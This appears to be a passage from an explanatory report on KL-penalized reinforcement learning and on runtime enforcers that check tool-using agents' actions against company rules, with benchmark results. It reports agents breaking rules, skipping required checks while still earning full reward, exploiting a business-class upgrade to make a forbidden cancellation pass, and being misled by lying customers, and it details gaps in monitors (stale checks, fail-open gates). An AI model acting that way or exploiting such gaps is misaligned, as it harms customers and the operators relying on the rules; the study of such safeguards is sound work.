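Researchers had already disagreed about whether models should stay close to human text. In a discussion of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, one participant called this closeness "more of a hack" and wanted a reward that captures what people care about. Such a reward is the better solution if people can write one, but closeness to human text protects against their mistakes if they can't judge complicated answers reliably. The optimum of the KL-penalized objective also has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence.

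A contributor to *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the penalty mainly keeps sentences natural, which would still let a model write fluent paragraphs that conclude it should cheat on the task. The opening post takes a more hopeful view, arguing that training methods that change the policy only a little at a time make bizarre strategies less likely, though not impossible, unless similar ones have already succeeded.

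*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward instead of the imitator. Removing the penalty led the policy to exploit the errors of an ordinary reward model, but with a pessimistic reward model the policy did better without the penalty, even though it moved far from the reference model. This suggests that moving far does little harm if the reward is reliable. The evidence is win rates against human answers, which don't rule out rare failures.

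### Training without the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used the penalty. Lambert reports that several developers have since dropped it. GLM-5's team removed it to speed up learning, and the published methods for the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have neither a penalty nor a reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β is zero, the objective no longer refers to the base model.

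A main reason is that more rewards now come from programs that check the result, which Lambert considers much harder to exploit than reward models. But these checks can also be poor. In *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a language model generated thousands of tasks for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A second model judged that 76% of the tasks had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution, and the team used that model to repair them. The final training method has no penalty. According to Lambert, a small penalty had made training collapses less severe but had also lowered the reward.

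Developers who drop the penalty often use a different limit. The program that writes answers and the program that updates the model can give slightly different probabilities for the same token, especially during long tasks. Ivison and colleagues ignore tokens whose two probabilities differ too much. This keeps training stable, but it doesn't keep the policy close to human demonstrations.

Removing the penalty can also end exploration too soon. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a model learned to write database queries. Without a penalty, its entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and its accuracy soon levelled off. With β set to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero afterwards, its choices stayed varied for longer and its accuracy kept improving.

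Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends to stay fairly close to its starting point, because it can reinforce only answers that the model already produces. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that this leads to solutions that diverge little from the base model, while supervised fine-tuning can lead to distant ones. Lambert cites an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate with directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 81% to 92%, and supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1%.

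It is less certain how much a small divergence protects a model's earlier abilities. *RL's Razor* found that divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in its experiments, but it did not test the largest models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so divergence explained about 27% of the variation.

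Both studies measured the divergence as an average over many prompts, which can hide a large change on a few of them. If the 60% example applied to one prompt in a thousand and nothing else changed, the average divergence would be only 0.002 nats.

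## Software agents: checking company rules before each action

Training on demonstrations makes a language model likely to follow instructions, but it doesn't make any action impossible. This matters more when the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks by calling tools. A tool is a function in other software, such as one that looks up or cancels a booking. The model calls a tool by writing its name and inputs.

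Suppose a company rule lets an airline's customer-service software agent cancel a booking only if the customer hasn't flown any part of it. In τ²-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks, the airline's cancellation tool checks little more than that the booking exists. The company's rules appear only in the model's written instructions. If the model fails to apply one, the cancellation goes through without an error message.

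### From a sentence to a rule

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. One of their examples covers bank transfers, and the airline's rule fits the same format:

| Part | Bank transfer | Airline booking |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to transfer money | The agent is about to cancel a booking |
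| Condition | The recipient is not a verified family member | The records don't confirm that every flight is still unflown |
| Response | Ask the user to confirm | Stop |

If every condition is true when the trigger occurs, the program carries out the response. It can also run a preset action, or tell the model which rule it is about to break and let it choose again.

The wording of the condition affects what happens when the airline's system returns no flight status. "The customer has flown part of the booking" would be false, so the cancellation would go through. The version in the table is true in that case, so the program stops the agent.

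AgentSpec intercepts each tool call after the model proposes it and before it runs. Checking the conditions takes 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents in the tests took 10 to 25 seconds to complete a task.

### One cancellation, step by step

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, follow a booking called RES123 through a similar enforcer. Their program, the monitor, keeps a list of completed tool calls and their results. A customer asks the agent to cancel the booking:

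1. The agent looks up RES123. No rule restricts lookups, so the monitor allows the call and records the result.
2. The agent proposes to cancel RES123. The monitor searches its list for an earlier check showing that the customer has flown no part of this booking. It finds none, blocks the call and tells the agent to run the check first.
3. The agent runs the check, which finds no flown flights.
4. The agent proposes the cancellation again. The monitor finds the check on its list, and the tool cancels the booking.

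The monitor tests this condition:

for every cancel(x), there is an earlier no_flown(x) with the result "true"

Both calls must concern the same booking x, but the condition doesn't say how recent the check must be. If the flight departed between steps 3 and 4, the old result would still satisfy the rule. A program that reads the flight status from the database at the moment of cancellation avoids this problem.

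### Why the check is outside the model

He and colleagues gave four models the airline's rules in writing and let them work through 50 tasks without an enforcer. Claude Opus 4.6 broke at least one rule in 18% of the tasks, and the three smaller models did so in 36% to 42%.

Reinforcement learning can encourage agents to skip rule checks if the reward depends only on the outcome. In one task, GPT-5.4-mini cancelled two bookings without checking whether the customer had flown. The benchmark gave it full credit because the final database matched the expected one. Training on that score would not reward an agent for running the check.

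Customers can also mislead the model. In another τ²-bench task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that agents without an enforcer succeeded at most once in 16 attempts. With an enforcer, they succeeded all 16 times, because it took the facts from the database rather than from the customer.

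A program outside the model applies the same test regardless of what the model has learned or how someone has manipulated it. Like the water tank's shield, it guarantees compliance only with rules that someone has written.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, a coding agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run a program in 422 cases. Hand-written rules flagged 333 of these programs, and the researchers let 58 of those run after judging them harmless. Many of the unflagged programs didn't contain the requested flaw. In simulated household tasks, the rules prevented every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 59% to 54%.

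### Blocking a call can save the task

That small loss is typical of enforcers, but Reddy and colleagues found that blocking forbidden calls can also help an agent finish its work. They ran GPT-4o-mini, an older, inexpensive model, five times on each of the 50 airline tasks. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. If an enforcer blocks a wrong cancellation that could have ruined the task, the agent can still try something else.

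Their enforcer consists of four short programs, called gates. They check whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the rules, whether the agent is trying to change the number of passengers, and whether it has read a record before changing it. A gate that blocks a call returns the reason to the agent.

The gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new attempts at each task gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks in which all five attempts succeeded rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 14% to 33%. The smaller rise in the other tasks could be due to chance.

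Reddy and colleagues then compared the blocked calls with the benchmark's correct solutions. They included a fifth gate, for basic economy fares, that was not in the main test.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correctly blocked | Change in success rate without this gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | +3 points |
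| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | +6 points |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | +4 points |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. A gate always makes the same decision in the same situation, so it repeats its mistakes. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement. It was the most accurate of the frequently used gates, but removing it lowered performance by only 2 points, so the source of the 12-point gain is less clear than they suggest.

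A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates. This test was not repeated, and the uncertainty range for the gain runs from almost zero to 21 points. The gates also made three tasks harder for GPT-5.2. In one task, the same gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, the gates did not help, and a bug in one gate blocked some valid calls.

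The researchers tested the gates on the same tasks they had written them for. They also didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the instructions would have worked as well, though stronger wording wouldn't help when a customer lies. If a gate crashes, the call goes through unchecked so that a software fault doesn't halt the service.

### Checking a plan before the first action

SOTERIA tries to prevent agents from getting stuck after a blocked call. Before acting, the model writes a plan as a flowchart, with tool calls as steps and conditions at each branch. A program called Dafny then tries to prove that every call has valid inputs, that no branch leads to a dead end, and that every route through the plan follows the rules.

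In an example from He and colleagues, a plan looks up a booking, calculates its age, cancels it if it is less than a day old and otherwise refuses. Dafny rejects this plan because it can cancel the booking without first checking whether the flight has already been flown. The model receives the error and can revise the plan up to eight times. If no version passes completely, the agent proceeds with the best one.

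While the agent works, it sees the remaining steps of the plan. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the cancellation branch disappears. The agent may depart from the plan, but the monitor still checks every call.

Checking a plan can also enforce required steps, which a program that only blocks calls can't do. For example, one rule for office tasks requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, and Dafny can reject any plan that leaves this step out.

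He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks: 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks involving files, documents and computer terminals. They compared it with four alternatives:

- written instructions only
- NeMo Guardrails, in which a language model judges each call
- AgentSpec
- Agent Behavioral Contracts, another rule-based monitor

An attempt counted as a success only if the agent completed the task without breaking a rule. These are the airline results:

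| Model | Success, instructions only | Success, AgentSpec | Success, SOTERIA | Tasks without a violation, AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 50% | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 36% | 62% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 26% | 70% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% | 56% | 88% | 86% |

SOTERIA had no violations on the 207 tasks with any model. This result is less impressive because the researchers counted violations using the same rules that the monitor enforces. They also corrected some of the rules and added missing ones while checking the results.

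The gains in completed tasks are more informative. In the retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 90% of the time with SOTERIA and 47% with instructions alone. Without a plan specifying when to make the change, the model often gathered everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a human.

SOTERIA did less well on the office tasks, with success rates of 9% to 19%. If violations are ignored, Opus completed 30% of these tasks with instructions alone and 19% with SOTERIA. When the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three plan revisions, SOTERIA averaged 51% and AgentSpec 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. SOTERIA also writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which made an airline task cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as with instructions alone.

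The agent still needed the monitor even with a plan. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent committed 12 violations using verified plans alone, because it didn't always follow them and some plans hadn't passed every check. Adding the monitor raised the success rate from 50% to 60%.

### Translating ordinary language

Under the airline's full cancellation rule, the customer must not have flown, and at least one of these must also be true: the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or travel insurance covers the reason for cancelling. A program that required all four would refuse almost every cancellation request.

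In SOTERIA, a language model drafts the rules, and people then compare them with the company's document clause by clause. This took a few hours for each set of tasks and produced 24 rules for the airline. Even so, the monitor's published rule accepts any booking with insurance, while one of the paper's example plans also requires a health or weather reason. An insured customer who had just changed their mind would therefore pass the monitor's check.

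Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write AgentSpec rules without such a review. It turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants. Its rule for driving in fog or rain limited the car to 30 km/h only in the fast lane. Its driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while the hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

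A program can find some of these mistakes before anyone uses the rules. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model draft rules, then checks them with a solver, a program that searches for combinations of facts satisfying a set of logical statements. The solver looks for a case that the draft allows but a more basic safety requirement forbids. For example, if a draft allowed every business-class cancellation, the solver could find a business-class booking that the customer had already partly flown. The search can't show that the basic requirements match what the company intended, so administrators still confirm the final rules.

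*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) automates more of the work. GPT-4o extracts rules from regulations and company handbooks, translates them into temporal logic, splits vague ones and merges duplicates. People may review the result. When an agent proposes an action, a second language-model agent retrieves the relevant rules and uses tools to decide which of the statements in those rules are true.

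Because some extracted rules may be wrong, each has a weight learned from examples of safe and unsafe actions. Suppose an action breaks one rule of weight w and everything else is equal. ShieldAgent gives the action a probability of

1 / (1 + e^w)

and compares it with the probability of not acting. For w = 2, these are 12% and 88%, a gap of 76 points. For w = 0.2, they are 45% and 55%. If the user tolerates a gap of 20 points, ShieldAgent blocks the first action and allows the second, even though both break a rule. The weights reduce false alarms, but they also turn strict constraints into preferences.

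ShieldAgent correctly judged about 91% of recorded web agent runs, compared with 73% to 85% for three other checkers. In many of these runs, researchers had manipulated the agents into breaking rules. ShieldAgent wrongly flagged about 5% of the safe runs. It took more than 30 seconds per run, far longer than AgentSpec's few milliseconds. When it advised an agent on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share of completed tasks that followed the rules rose from 23% to 51%.

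### Facts the program cannot see

A database contains the time of a booking, but it may not show whether the customer clearly agreed to cancel it. *Think Before You Act* (October 2026) describes JevAct, a system that uses ordinary code to check dates, amounts and other facts in the tool records. A small language model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation and confirmed the details. JevAct treats an answer as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less.

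In a single airline test with GPT-4.1, the success rate was 50% without checks, 68% with the code alone and 72% with the code and the conversation questions, so the questions added little, if any, improvement. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose for four of six models and fell for the other two.

The researchers also examined 101 incorrect calls from development runs and found that 42 broke none of the airline rules covered by the system's questions. In those calls, the agent had misunderstood what the customer wanted. For example, an agent could cancel the wrong one of a customer's two bookings without breaking any company rule.

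After JevAct rejects two proposals, it lets the next one through without a check. This prevents endless loops, but an agent that keeps proposing a forbidden action can still break a rule.

Some facts are in neither the database nor the conversation. If a customer says they are cancelling because of illness, a program can check that the insurance covers illness but not whether the customer is ill. The airline has to accept the claim, ask for a document or send the case to staff.

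### Harm from a series of permitted actions

In the task where GPT-5.4-mini cancelled two bookings, it first upgraded one of them to business class, which made that booking eligible for cancellation. The airline's rules weren't meant to allow this workaround. SOTERIA's monitor would have blocked the cancellation until the agent ran the flown-status check. But if the agent had run the check and looked up the upgraded booking again, the published rules for changing and cancelling bookings would have allowed both the upgrade and the cancellation.

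A gate that reads only the current database can't detect the problem, because the ticket is in business class by then. A monitor that records earlier calls could block cancellations that rely on an upgrade made in the same conversation, but someone has to think of that rule. Limits on single actions have a similar gap. A $100 cap on each compensation voucher doesn't stop an agent from issuing ten of them unless the program also keeps a running total.

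*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, estimates where a series of actions is leading. One example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and going to the front door are each harmless alone, but together they can start a fire.

ProbGuard describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often the agent moved from one combination of facts to another in recorded runs. If the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, the estimated probability of that step is 17%. A program uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will never reach the forbidden state. If the chance is 86% and the user requires 90%, the program intervenes.

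The probabilistic shields for the slippery grid world assumed that the robot would act as safely as possible after its next move. ProbGuard instead assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the recordings, so it can warn about a careless habit. Its estimates may become wrong if further training changes the agent's behavior.

In simulated household tasks, the ProbGuard researchers compared stopping the agent with warning it and letting it choose again:

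| Response | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41% | 59% |
| Stop | 50% | 21% | 41% |
| Stop | 90% | 3% | 10% |
| Warn | 90% | 14% | 48% |

Stopping at the strictest setting prevented most of the harm, but also most of the useful work. Warnings allowed far more useful work, but the agent could ignore them.

ProbGuard also warned of the violation in advance in all seven simulated driving scenarios. At a required safety level of 30%, it raised no false alarms, and its earliest warning came almost 16 seconds ahead. But in one scenario, the warning came only a hundredth of a second before the violation. Raising the level to 50% caused false alarms in 75% of the safe tests, and raising it to 70% caused them in all of the safe tests.

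Each ProbGuard model was built from only 30 recorded runs. ProbGuard calculates that a statistical guarantee would need at least 185 runs for driving and between 530 and 100,000 for the household tasks. It also needs someone to define the unsafe state. ShieldAgent can take its definitions from a handbook, but it checks each action as the agent proposes it, while ProbGuard predicts further ahead. Neither would detect the upgrade workaround as a violation unless the rules or the list of facts covered it.

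### Limits during training

All these enforcers check a model already in use and leave it unchanged. GPT-5.2 still proposed forbidden changes in 43 of the 250 attempts with gates, so removing the gates would let such changes through.

Limits during training, by contrast, are meant to contain a model whose behaviour is still changing. In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened the limits on its models' network access while they train. These limits restrict what a model can reach, whatever it has learned.
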